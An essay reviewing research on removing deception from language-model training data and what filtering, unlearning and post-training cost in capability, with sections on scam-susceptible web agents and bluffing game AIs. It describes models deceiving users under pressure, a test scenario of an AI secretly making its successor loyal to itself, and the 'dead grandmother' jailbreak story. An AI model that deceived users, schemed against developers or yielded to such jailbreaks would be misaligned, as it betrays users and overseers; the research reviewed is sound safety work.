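The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that this tendency is sensible. In his truth-default theory, people normally accept what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that doesn't fit the facts or a warning from someone else. Bond and DePaulo's experiments typically used equal numbers of lies and truths, but most everyday statements are honest. If one statement in 20 is a lie, a judge with the accuracy rates above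 will be right

0.95 × 61% + 0.05 × 47% = 60%

of the time, while someone who believes everything will be right 95% of the time. That person will also fall for every lie, which is a bad policy for the clerk who pays the timber supplier.

Levine's theory fits the evidence that people usually discover lies later, from documents, witnesses or confessions, and seldom from the liar's manner. The theory also suggests that a model trained on a corpus without deception could still learn to trust people, but not to treat a change of bank details as a reason to stop trusting them.

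A model can read many lies without learning what they sound like. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, asked people and Llama 3.3, an open model, to rewrite true and invented accounts of personal events until an automatic lie detector changed its verdict. Llama made 91% of the invented accounts pass as true, compared with 53% for people. But it made only 4% of the true accounts look invented, compared with 52% for people. The people in the study seem to have had a better sense of how lies read, even though people are poor at catching them. Whatever the instructions, Llama made generic changes that the detector counted as signs of truth. Its later training as a helpful assistant may partly explain this.

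### Irony, manners and things left unsaid

A friend comes in soaking wet and says, "Lovely weather." She knows this is false, but she isn't lying, because she expects you to realise that she doesn't mean it, whereas a liar hopes you won't. Irony can therefore be explained without referring to deception. A model that had never read about lies might understand ironic remarks quite well but mistake real lies for jokes or errors.

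Implicature, a term from the philosopher Paul Grice, is what a speaker suggests without saying it. In an example adapted from Grice, a professor writes a reference for a philosophy student that mentions only good English and regular attendance. The reader assumes that the professor is trying to be helpful, and concludes that the student is bad at philosophy. This inference depends on trust rather than deception. Mary used the same kind of inference to mislead John when she told him that Valentino had mononucleosis, so implicature is applied.

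A lot of politeness is also honest. "Could you pass the salt?" is worded as a question about ability, but it deceives nobody. White lies, however, are meant to deceive. Gao and colleagues describe children who receive a disappointing present and hide their disappointment by saying something like "I like how soft it is." We can explain the rule "say thank you" without referring to deception, but we can't explain why a child should pretend to like the present without it.

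The psychologist Francesca Happé used a story about a double bluff to test theory of mind. Soldiers ask a prisoner where his army's tanks are. He knows they expect him to lie, so he tells them the truth to make them look in the wrong place. To a reader without the idea of lying, his answer would look like a betrayal of his own side.

### How many plots need a deceiver?

No published study seems to measure the share of plots that depend on deception. The closest thing may be Vladimir Propp's 1928 study of Russian folktales, which broke their plots into 31 kinds of event. At least four of these involve deception: the villain attempts a trick, the victim falls for it, a false hero claims the credit, and someone exposes him. But no tale has to contain all 31, so this count doesn't give the share of tales that depend on deception.

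The table covers the 14 plays listed as comedies in the First Folio, the 1623 collection of Shakespeare's plays. It sorts them by whether a main plot would no longer work if no character could deceive another. The sorting relies on judgement, and a small sample from one playwright who was fond of disguises can't represent fiction in general.

| Would a main plot collapse? | Plays |
|---|---|
| Yes (10) | *The Two Gentlemen of Verona*, *The Merry Wives of Windsor*, *Measure for Measure*, *Much Ado About Nothing*, *The Merchant of Venice*, *As You Like It*, *The Taming of the Shrew*, *All's Well That Ends Well*, *Twelfth Night*, *The Winter's Tale* |
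| Arguable (2) | *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, *The Tempest* |
| No (2) | *The Comedy of Errors*, *Love's Labour's Lost* |

*The Comedy of Errors* has two pairs of identical twins, and its many false beliefs arise because people mistake one twin for the other. *The Winter's Tale* has false beliefs that come from both mistakes and deception. King Leontes convinces himself, without anyone lying to him, that his wife is unfaithful. The ending works only because her friend Paulina lets him believe for 16 years that his wife is dead.

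Narrators can also be wrong or dishonest. The butler who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* misleads readers mostly because he won't admit certain things to himself. The doctor who narrates Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* is the murderer, and he describes the evening of the crime in carefully chosen true sentences that leave out the killing. Readers can understand the butler if they know that people misjudge themselves, but they need the idea of deliberate deception to understand the doctor.

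AI-only removal and lies removal should keep all of these works. A document filter set to methods removal would probably delete the ten plays in the top row, including every scene where a character is only jealous, grieving or mistaken. For theory of mind, losing those scenes might matter more than losing the tricks, because fiction often states directly what people think, want and have failed to notice, which manuals and product pages rarely do. Token filtering would keep more of each play, but the result could be strange. In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Claudio rejects Hero at the altar because a villain has tricked him into thinking she is unfaithful. Without the trick, he would reject her for no apparent reason.

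## What have filtering experiments shown about the cost?

The best evidence on how filtering out deception would affect a language model comes from experiments that removed other material from the training data, such as dangerous biology, medicine or discussion of AI. Researchers trained a model on the remaining text and compared it with one trained on everything. In most of these experiments, the filtered model lost much of what the filtering targeted and very little else.

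### Dangerous biology and weapons

EleutherAI wanted to train 6.9-billion-parameter models with as little knowledge as possible of the biology behind biological weapons. It used a language model to compile a blocklist of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter of two filters deleted every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The milder filter sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which restored almost half of them.

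When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer on its own, they did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Although they lacked the facts about dangerous biology, they could still answer questions about it when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer.

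Chen and colleagues removed less of their target. They describe their model only as medium-sized and give no figure for the share of text they deleted. Accuracy on questions related to weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing would score 25%, the loss as a share of what the model knew was

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%.

The researchers found no significant drop in the model's performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology. But the model also kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing on the knowledge the filter targeted, and we should expect a filter that removes little of its target to do little damage elsewhere. When the researchers made the filter stricter, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most.

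Both teams kept the amount of training text constant, EleutherAI by repeating some of the text that had passed the filter, and Chen and colleagues by starting from a larger pool. Their results therefore measure the effect of removing certain content, without any effect from having less text.

### Medicine and its nearest neighbour

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content from training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared document filtering with token filtering in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the stronger form of token filtering, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

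The researchers measured the damage by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. It would need about 1/30 of the compute used for the largest document-filtered model, or about 1/7,000 of that used for the largest token-filtered model. Each further improvement in prediction takes much more compute than the last, so the token-filtered model was not 7,000 times worse at medicine. But the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one reply described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

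Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, and neither method noticeably affected other sciences or subjects outside science. Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens and found that heavier filtering made models worse at everything, although larger models made up for some of the loss by learning more from the remaining text.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also removed medicine from the training data and measured the loss on questions at three levels of relatedness to it. The filtered models, which had about a billion parameters and were trained with 20% of tokens removed, assigned lower probability to the correct answers than an unfiltered model did. The table gives the increase in loss, so higher numbers are worse.

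| Subject of the questions | Documents removed | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.27 | 3.04 |
| Biology | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| General subjects | 0.03 | 0.12 |

With either method, models lost about a third as much knowledge of biology as of medicine, and very little of general subjects. Token filtering removed more medical knowledge, but also more biology. Rathi and Radford also ran a fairer test, comparing the methods when both had removed the same amount of medical knowledge, and found that token filtering did less damage to biology.

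Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model did slightly better than the unfiltered one on ordinary web text, presumably because it had spent more of its training on such text. A general score can therefore stay level or improve while a neighbouring subject gets clearly worse.

### Text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the experiment closest to removing deception, because the text they targeted included stories and papers about AIs that scheme. One part of their blocklist caught general discussion of AI, and the other caught unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Together, the two parts flagged 9.30% of the text in the main stage of pretraining and 7.88% in the final stage, far more than removing only text about AI would.

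The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with a choice of two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to do what the developers asked. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training. Picking at random would give 50%.

| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
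|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus examples of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus examples of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added examples were synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text. They covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the drop to 6% suggests the models learned something general. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding them alone.

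After post-training, the average score on seven ordinary benchmarks was 0.49 for the unfiltered model and 0.48 for the filtered one. Scores for general knowledge (0.53) and school mathematics (0.35) didn't change. The largest fall, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of knowledge about the letters in words. There is no obvious reason why training on less text about AI would make a model worse at spelling, and the team trained each model only once, so the whole difference could be chance. Models trained with added good examples, the method that worked best, averaged lower, at 0.45 to 0.47.

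None of the seven benchmarks is mainly about AI, so the averages don't show how much knowledge of AI the filtered model lost. The scenarios don't show this either, because they measure what a model tends to choose, not its knowledge or abilities. A model might pick the honest option more often and still be just as capable of lying.

Tice and colleagues don't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. They mainly worry that a model trained this way would be much worse at reasoning about AI, and so less useful for alignment research and for advising policymakers and the public about the risks. They add that the filtered model had seen almost no examples of an AI facing a high-stakes decision, whereas the added documents often showed one considering a harmful action and rejecting it. They still see a case for removing some narrow material, such as detailed accounts of how developers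 monitor a model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues had similarly suggested filtering out research papers that describe effective strategies for AIs to scheme or deceive.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

A developer can also train on everything but confine some of the knowledge to a part of the network that can be switched off. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of the network for biology and let articles labelled as biology change only that part. After training, they set that part's parameters to zero.

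They compared this with two document filters. One removed only the biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The removable part worked better than either filter, because the model lost more biology knowledge for any given level of general ability. But this method also made the model learn general knowledge about 6% more slowly.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The main model had 800 million parameters and was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each subject. Performance was scored as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match it, so 1 means no loss and 0.5 matches an ordinary model halfway through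 training. The average score on general text was 0.99 with ordinary filtering and nearly as high with removable modules.

They also trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject, with little change in general ability. But Roland and colleagues point out that a large model without the virology module still predicts virology better than a small one.

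Of the subjects in this experiment, cybersecurity involves the most deception. But the cybersecurity text removed consisted of research papers, and was about 0.25% the size of the general material. The general web pages and code probably still contained plenty about passwords, phishing and signature checks, so the model could still have learned why people need to prove who they are.

Another of their results matters more for deception, because labels for deception would be unreliable. When the researchers hid half of the labels and treated unlabelled text as general, filtering worked poorly. The filtered models still scored 0.85 on the subjects they weren't supposed to learn, compared with 0.60 for models with removable modules. This may be because unlabelled virology papers mostly change the module that has already specialised in virology, so switching it off also removes what the model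 learned from them.

### Does the damage stop at the border?

With protein models, the data to remove can be separated almost cleanly from the data to keep. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as language models learn from words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. They measured the correlation between each model's predictions about mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement.

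Without the filter, moving from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196. With it, the gain was only 0.071. For other proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231. Viral proteins evidently teach a model little about the rest, and a database can state which organism each protein comes from. (The filter didn't provide lasting protection, since restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences took at most about $80 of computing.)

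Subjects are harder to separate in ordinary text. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) tested unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. The researchers sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas and tried to remove 50 passages at a time. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on questions about those 50 passages, 3.6 points on other passages in the same area, and 2.9 points on passages from different areas.

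The 2.9 points don't predict how much damage a filter would do, because the method in that test pushes the model away from the unwanted text and does nothing to protect everything else. Gentler methods did much less damage. But the damage decreased with distance for all three methods tested, as it did in Glarou and Jaggi's filtering experiment.

One reason for this is entanglement, where two kinds of knowledge share structure inside the network. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this with six small models trained on the same Wikipedia text, about 3.7% of which was biology. The models differed in how separately they stored biology from other knowledge. They then made each model forget biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge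 as the models that stored biology most separately with two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times as much with a third. The training method may also have changed the models in other ways, but differences in the text or the unlearning method can't explain the result.

Filtering doesn't overwrite anything, so it avoids this problem. But two kinds of knowledge can also be mixed together in the corpus. If an accounting manual explains both how to record a sale and how people fake one, deleting the manual removes both lessons. Other manuals may still teach how to record a sale, so the amount of useful knowledge lost depends on how often the two lessons appear separately. Roland and colleagues warn that when unwanted abilities overlap heavily with wanted ones, there may be no way to separate them cleanly.

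### Removing a topic and removing a relation

Medicine is a topic, and texts about it usually contain words such as "catheter" that are rare elsewhere. Deception, however, is a relation between what somebody says or does, what is true, and what they want somebody else to believe. The same message, "Our bank details have changed", is a routine notice when a supplier sends it and a fraud when an impostor does.

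This suggests several reasons why the experiments could understate the cost of removing deception. One is that medicine has a few close neighbours, while deception has many, including cryptography, auditing, military history, animal behaviour and most of fiction. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a filter increases loss by 0.44 on neighbouring subjects and by 0.03 on everything else, as Glarou and Jaggi's document filter did. If neighbouring subjects make up 5% of what people ask a model about, the average increase is

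0.05 × 0.44 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.05.

If they make up 40%, it is 0.19, almost four times as much, even though the damage to each subject is the same.

A developer would probably also need a harsher filter to get the same effect. EleutherAI suspects that filtering works on precise knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, because only a small set of documents teaches it. Filtering works less well on general tendencies, which could explain some disappointing attempts to filter out toxic language. Deception involves both precise knowledge, such as how to forge an invoice, and general tendencies, such as telling people what they want to hear, which a model can pick up from almost any novel.

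A model can also learn a lot from small traces of a subject. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. They call filtering a "blunt instrument", partly because their classifier identifies text related to medical knowledge, which isn't necessarily the text that makes a model good at medicine. A deception filter would have the same problem with a story that never mentions a lie but keeps track of what each character knows. To catch such stories, a developer would have to remove far more text, and heavy filtering hurt performance on every subject in Rathi and Radford's tests.

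In one experiment, Roland and colleagues removed something closer to a kind of plot than a topic. They trained small models on synthetic children's stories with 48 labelled themes, and one of the themes they removed was a deadline or time limit. The filtered models scored 0.96 on the themes that were kept, so filtering did little harm to those. But they still scored 0.65 on deadline stories, which they hadn't been trained on, presumably because they had learned most of what they needed from other stories. The stories had reliable labels, which a real corpus wouldn't have for deception.

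The loss could easily go unnoticed on the usual benchmarks. If 20 questions in a test of 1,000 require understanding deception, and a model's accuracy on those 20 falls from 60% to 25%, it gets seven fewer right and its overall score falls by 0.7 percentage points. That is less than the difference between Tice and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models, which may have been due to chance. EleutherAI warns that removing so much text could change a model's behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

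There are also reasons to expect a smaller loss of ability. Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI, which is also fairly scattered, appearing in business news, science fiction and research papers, and this made little measurable difference to general ability. Wrongly deleting harmless text may not matter much either. According to Shilov and colleagues, EleutherAI's classifier caught 98% of its target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were real targets. EleutherAI's stricter filter didn't use the classifier to spare harmless documents, and the model's general scores still held up, probably because other documents repeated most of what was lost.

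Rare knowledge is more vulnerable, and a model can lose it even when its examples stay in the corpus. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes an 11.5-million-parameter model that had a rule for matching a pronoun to a name, even when a different pronoun was more common overall. Changing how often the pronouns appeared in the training text could make the model lose the rule without deleting any example of it, and the model's overall loss didn't reveal this. Doubting a statement is also an exception to a common pattern, so a filter that removed most lies might leave a model that rarely doubts anything, even if it had still read some accounts of fraud. A pronoun rule in a tiny model is weak evidence for this, but it shows that counting deleted examples can miss lost knowledge.

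## Can a model recognise deception it was never taught about?

Suppose the building firm in Leeds uses an AI model that has never read about deceit to manage its accounts. The model receives an email saying that the timber supplier's bank details have changed. It knows that companies sometimes change banks and that suppliers like prompt payment, so it updates the record and sends £48,000. Anyone willing to lie to the model can make it do harm, even if the model itself is honest.

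The same problem would make the model easy to misuse. People already get round models' refusals with made-up stories, such as one about a dead grandmother who used to recite the forbidden recipe at bedtime. A model that can't imagine that the story is made up has little reason to refuse. MiguelDev, commenting on scasper's *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), a post about removing unwanted knowledge and abilities from models, warned that a model taught only harmless information would become "a rabbit" among predators.

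Rules could protect such a model against the frauds its developers had thought of. For example, a rule could make it phone the supplier to confirm any request to change bank details, even if it had never learned why. But if somebody impersonated the managing director by email and asked for £2,000 of gift cards, the rule wouldn't apply, and the model would have no basis for connecting the two requests.

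### Spotting lies and telling them

In a comment on scasper's post, Dearnaley, who proposed monitoring deceit inside models, distinguished knowing facts from knowing how to do things. The basic facts about deceit are as useful for avoiding it as for committing it. Deceiving people and noticing deceit are separate but overlapping skills. Engineers already train them separately in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fakes and another learns to tell them from real examples.

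People's abilities also suggest that deceiving and detecting deception are separate skills. Nearly everyone has told lies, yet the judges in Bond and DePaulo's experiments recognised only 47% of the lies they were shown. The bank stopped the false timber payment by checking the age of an account, which doesn't require the ability to write a convincing email.

Dearnaley saw a difficulty with filtering. A filter seems unlikely to reliably damage a model's skill at deceiving while sparing its skill at noticing deception, because the model can often learn both from the same sentence. From a report that a false web address was one letter out, for example, a fraudster can learn what to register and a clerk can learn what to look for. Dearnaley thought some methods applied after pretraining might do better.

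These arguments come from a comment thread, and nobody seems to have tested them on a model trained without deception. The closest experiments removed or added toxic language (insults, threats and obscenity).

### What models learn from toxic text

Developers have filtered toxic text out of training data for years to make models less likely to produce it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the other effects of this filtering. They scored web documents for toxicity with an automatic classifier, removed those above various thresholds, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of the corpus. They then trained all the models further on the same labelled examples of toxic language and tested how well each could identify it.

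The models whose training data was most heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least of it and were the worst at identifying it. On every identification test, the models that did best were trained on data from an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents.

Filtering also affected performance on questions unrelated to toxicity. The strictest filter removed 39% of the corpus and lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller corpus may have caused this drop. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because the inverse filter removed 8% of the text and raised the average by 1.7%, while an ordinary filter that removed only 5% lowered it by 0.7%.

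In another experiment, the researchers removed whole sources from The Pile, one at a time. Books make up about 7% of the dataset and would include many of its stories about liars. Removing them lowered the score on the hardest identification test from 84.1 to 82.6. The drop is small, but every model was later trained on labelled examples, which may have made up for some of the loss.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggest why examples of something bad might help a model to recognise it. A model can represent a concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so some of them overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept i by its largest overlap with any other concept j:

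Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions along the same line. Three concepts in a flat plane can do no better than to point 120° apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are only 10° apart, their entanglement is 0.98. A detector for one will then keep going off for the other, and an attempt to suppress one will suppress both.

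To see how this depends on the training data, the researchers trained a toy model with four dimensions on 12 artificial sequence patterns. Perfectly even spacing would give an average entanglement of about 0.43, but the figure for the common patterns was around 0.8. Rare patterns were even more entangled, but moved closer to the level of the others as the researchers added more examples. If toxicity or deceit behaves like these patterns, a model that has seen very little of it will tend to confuse it with something else.

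The researchers then trained models of about a billion parameters on the same 20 billion or so tokens of cleaned web text, plus between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The models got steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan rose. Simple classifiers fitted to the attention heads of the model with the most 4chan text were on average about one percentage point more accurate than those fitted to the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). So the model trained without 4chan could still recognise a good deal of toxic language, perhaps because even cleaned web text contains some.

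The extra data made a much larger difference to how easily the researchers could correct the models. They used steering, which shifts the activity of selected heads away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. The table shows the toxicity of the output on a scale from 0 to 100 and the loss on ordinary text, where higher means worse.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
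| Cleaned only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Cleaned only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data started out more toxic than the clean model. However, weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did less damage to general ability. The benefit shrank when the share of 4chan data rose above 10%, though steered models still did better than with none. A common form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers showed a similar pattern. Toxicity after this training was 38.9 with no 4chan data, 27.5 with 10%, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%.

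4chan contains many examples of abuse but isn't a guide to recognising it, so the experiment is most relevant to removing lies from training data. By analogy, a model needs to read some lies, as well as explanations of lying, to represent deceit clearly. The analogy isn't exact, because the models trained on more 4chan data also read more text overall, and because lies aren't as clearly labelled as 4chan posts.

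Dearnaley favours keeping bad examples in the corpus and labelling them, so that a model learns to tell good behaviour from bad and can then stick to the good. Li and colleagues tried two versions of this, and the models scored 22.0 and 19.0 for toxicity, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. Their toxicity was about the same as that of the strongly steered model trained without 4chan, and their loss was lower. But labelling needs the same kind of classifier as filtering, and a lie that the classifier misses would go into the corpus marked as honest.

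### Why medicine is easier to notice

Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict all this. Their filtered models had learned very little medicine, but simple classifiers fitted to those models could separate medical words from others almost as well as classifiers fitted to an unfiltered model. This gap shrank as the models grew.

The researchers then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens replaced by placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

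The filtered models were poor at a finer distinction, between text on neurology and text on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think this explains why their results differ from those on toxicity. A model that has never trained on words like "catheter" can detect that they are unfamiliar, which is enough for it to refuse but not to tell the two fields apart. Toxic language mostly consists of words the model has seen many times in harmless sentences, so to recognise it the model must have learned how those words combine.

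Writing about deception uses some unusual words, such as "phishing" and "malingering". If all such writing were removed from a model's training data, these words would probably be unfamiliar to the model, and it could learn to decline questions that contain them. It would then give no advice about phishing, even to people who want to avoid it.

Deceptive messages themselves are more like toxic language, because deceivers use ordinary words. "Our bank details have changed" is a common sentence made of common words. An insult is often clear from the text alone, but a false notice may differ from a genuine one only in who sent it. A skilled deceiver also tries to make the message look familiar, so a model that relies on noticing unfamiliar text is likely to miss it.

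Such a model would still detect that clumsy lies are unusual. But if it distinguishes kinds of oddness as poorly as the filtered models distinguished branches of medicine, it won't be able to tell a fraud from a joke or a typing error. For example, it might mistake a scam email for a genuine bill with spelling errors and pay it.

### Training away the lies but keeping the knowledge

A developer can train the finished model not to deceive instead of filtering the corpus, which leaves the knowledge in place. Tang and Khanna (2026) did this in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* with two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, versions of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. QwQ correctly said where Concorde was assembled when asked neutrally. When instructed to please a user who had guessed wrongly, it restated the right answer in its private reasoning and then agreed with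 the user.

The researchers collected questions on which a model had given in to pressure like this. They trained it to give the same reasoning and answer under that pressure as it had given without it. This removed nearly all the deception on new questions of the same kind, and scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

But the models also became worse at following other instructions. They often revealed a surprise they had been told to keep secret, and the rate at which QwQ followed the instruction "never use commas" fell from 100% to 20%. The honest answers in the training examples came from conversations without the pressure, so the models had learned to reason as if the instructions weren't there. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness.

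In their own method, PACT, the reasoning in each training example now begins with a statement that the pressure is present and should not change the answer. The model is also trained to follow harmless instructions, including requests to keep secrets. The table lists the DeepSeek model's result first and QwQ's second.

| Training | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, out of 30 | Ordinary instructions followed |
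|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4%, 66.6% | 28, 27 | 82.4%, 94.2% |
| Honest answers copied from neutral conversations | 2.5%, 0.7% | 2, 2 | 54.8%, 74.8% |
| PACT | 2.5%, 1.0% | 25, 28 | 81.4%, 93.6% |

Both changes were necessary. With only the acknowledgement, the models kept 6 and 9 secrets. With only the practice in following instructions, they kept most secrets, but their reasoning mentioned the user in 15% and 40% of cases, so someone monitoring it would usually have seen no sign of the pressure.

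But PACT also made the models agree less often with users who suggested the *correct* answer. Agreement fell from 89% to 53% for the DeepSeek model and from 92% to 77% for QwQ. Most of the drop came from questions that the models couldn't answer unaided. On those questions they also nearly stopped accepting false suggestions, which the DeepSeek model had previously accepted 45% of the time and QwQ 58%. In this narrow setting, training against dishonesty made the models less gullible, because both dishonesty and gullibility came from a readiness to agree.

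A little further training can bring the deception back. Tang and Khanna also didn't test whether their models could still spot lies told by others, so Dearnaley's suggestion about methods applied after pretraining remains untested. But these models had already read about lying, and nothing in the training was meant to make them forget it. They could also keep a surprise party secret and still refuse to confirm a false fact. A model trained on a deception-free corpus might have trouble distinguishing keeping a secret from lying, because it would also have read few accounts of secrets that people were glad to have kept from them.

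### Agents that know about scams and pay anyway

A model that knows about deception may not use that knowledge. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites from reported cases, including fake shops, investment schemes and job offers. They gave ordinary tasks on these sites to web agents, which are models that can click, type and pay. Every site showed a sign of the fraud before the agent could complete the final step.

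Six recent models completed that step on between 11% and 35% of the scam tasks. But when the researchers asked them directly whether a site was legitimate, they identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them, and wrongly flagged at most 9% of the legitimate sites. The six didn't include the strongest current models, so the best agents may do better.

Most of the failures involved payments. Agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had first mentioned a specific risk. One agent paid a site 200 roubles after noting that the payment would release a bonus of only 100 roubles. Another confirmed an investment with a promised return of 8,000% in 450 days. Deceived agents that had voiced a concern usually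 justified going ahead by pointing to the user's request, although a request to book a flat, for example, doesn't imply accepting whatever terms the landlord adds.

These agents had the relevant knowledge and didn't act on it, so keeping deception in the corpus isn't enough to prevent gullibility. It probably still helps a great deal. The same models completed between 94% and 100% of their tasks on legitimate sites. A model that assumed every site was honest might complete a similar share of the scams, roughly three to nine times as many as these agents did. That is an upper estimate, because a model could reject some of the offers, such as 100 roubles for 200, as bad bargains even if it believed they were sincere.

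The scam sites also followed fixed scripts. Another AI agent playing the scammer could answer questions, invent references and change its story. That would be a harder test for any model, especially one that accepts what it is told.

A one-sentence warning helped more than anything else the researchers tried. Added to the user's request, it said that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. Across three of the models, the warning reduced how often agents were deceived by 24 percentage points, while their completion of legitimate tasks fell by only 3 points. Telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. The warning's effect fits Levine's theory that people believe what they hear until something makes them suspicious. It made the agents use what they already knew about scams. A model that had never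 read about scams could follow the instruction to check, but it wouldn't know what to check for.

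## Could a model work out deception for itself?

A model that had never read about scams might still work out that people can mislead one another. Removing deception from the corpus would then reduce capability less than it first appears, and improve safety less too, because the model could rebuild some of what it lost. Game-playing programs and simulated robots have learned to mislead others without reading any text, so deception can arise without human examples. How much a language model could rebuild depends on the kind of knowledge and on what the model encounters after pretraining.

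### Programs that learned to bluff

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes Pluribus, a program that learned six-player poker only by playing against copies of itself. It began by choosing at random. After each practice hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much more or less each alternative would have won. It kept a running total of these differences, called regret, and made choices with higher totals more often.

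Suppose a program like this plays Rosa's part in the one-bet poker game, and its copy in Tom's seat folds to 80% of bets. Betting a losing hand wins $1 four times in five and loses $1 otherwise, for an average gain of $0.60, while checking gains nothing. The program's regret for not bluffing goes up, so it bluffs more, without needing any concept of a lie. The copy then learns to call more often, until extra bluffs stop making money.

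Practice can produce deceptive strategies that people haven't written down. The poker program Pluribus trained for eight days, using about $144 of computing. It then played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won about $5 a hand if each chip is worth a dollar, according to Facebook AI (2019). Pluribus gave up some plays that professionals advise against, but often made another that they consider a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that an earlier program, Libratus, beat champions in 2017 with very large bets that top players didn't use at the time.

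Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the ranks of their 40 pieces from the other. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes DeepNash, which learned the game without examples of human play and won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong players online. In one match, DeepNash chased an opponent's piece with a low-ranked Scout as if the Scout were the 10, the strongest piece. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost the Spy.

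DeepNash had no explicit model of what its opponent believed. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "bluffing" because that is how a human observer would naturally describe the play. The Scout's chase still fits the working definition of deception, because the opponent responded as if the piece were a 10 and DeepNash gained from that response. A former world champion helped find weaknesses in successive versions of the program, so people had some influence on it.

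A newer program, Ataraxos, cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It beat the most decorated human player with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). It learned to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces entirely from games against itself.

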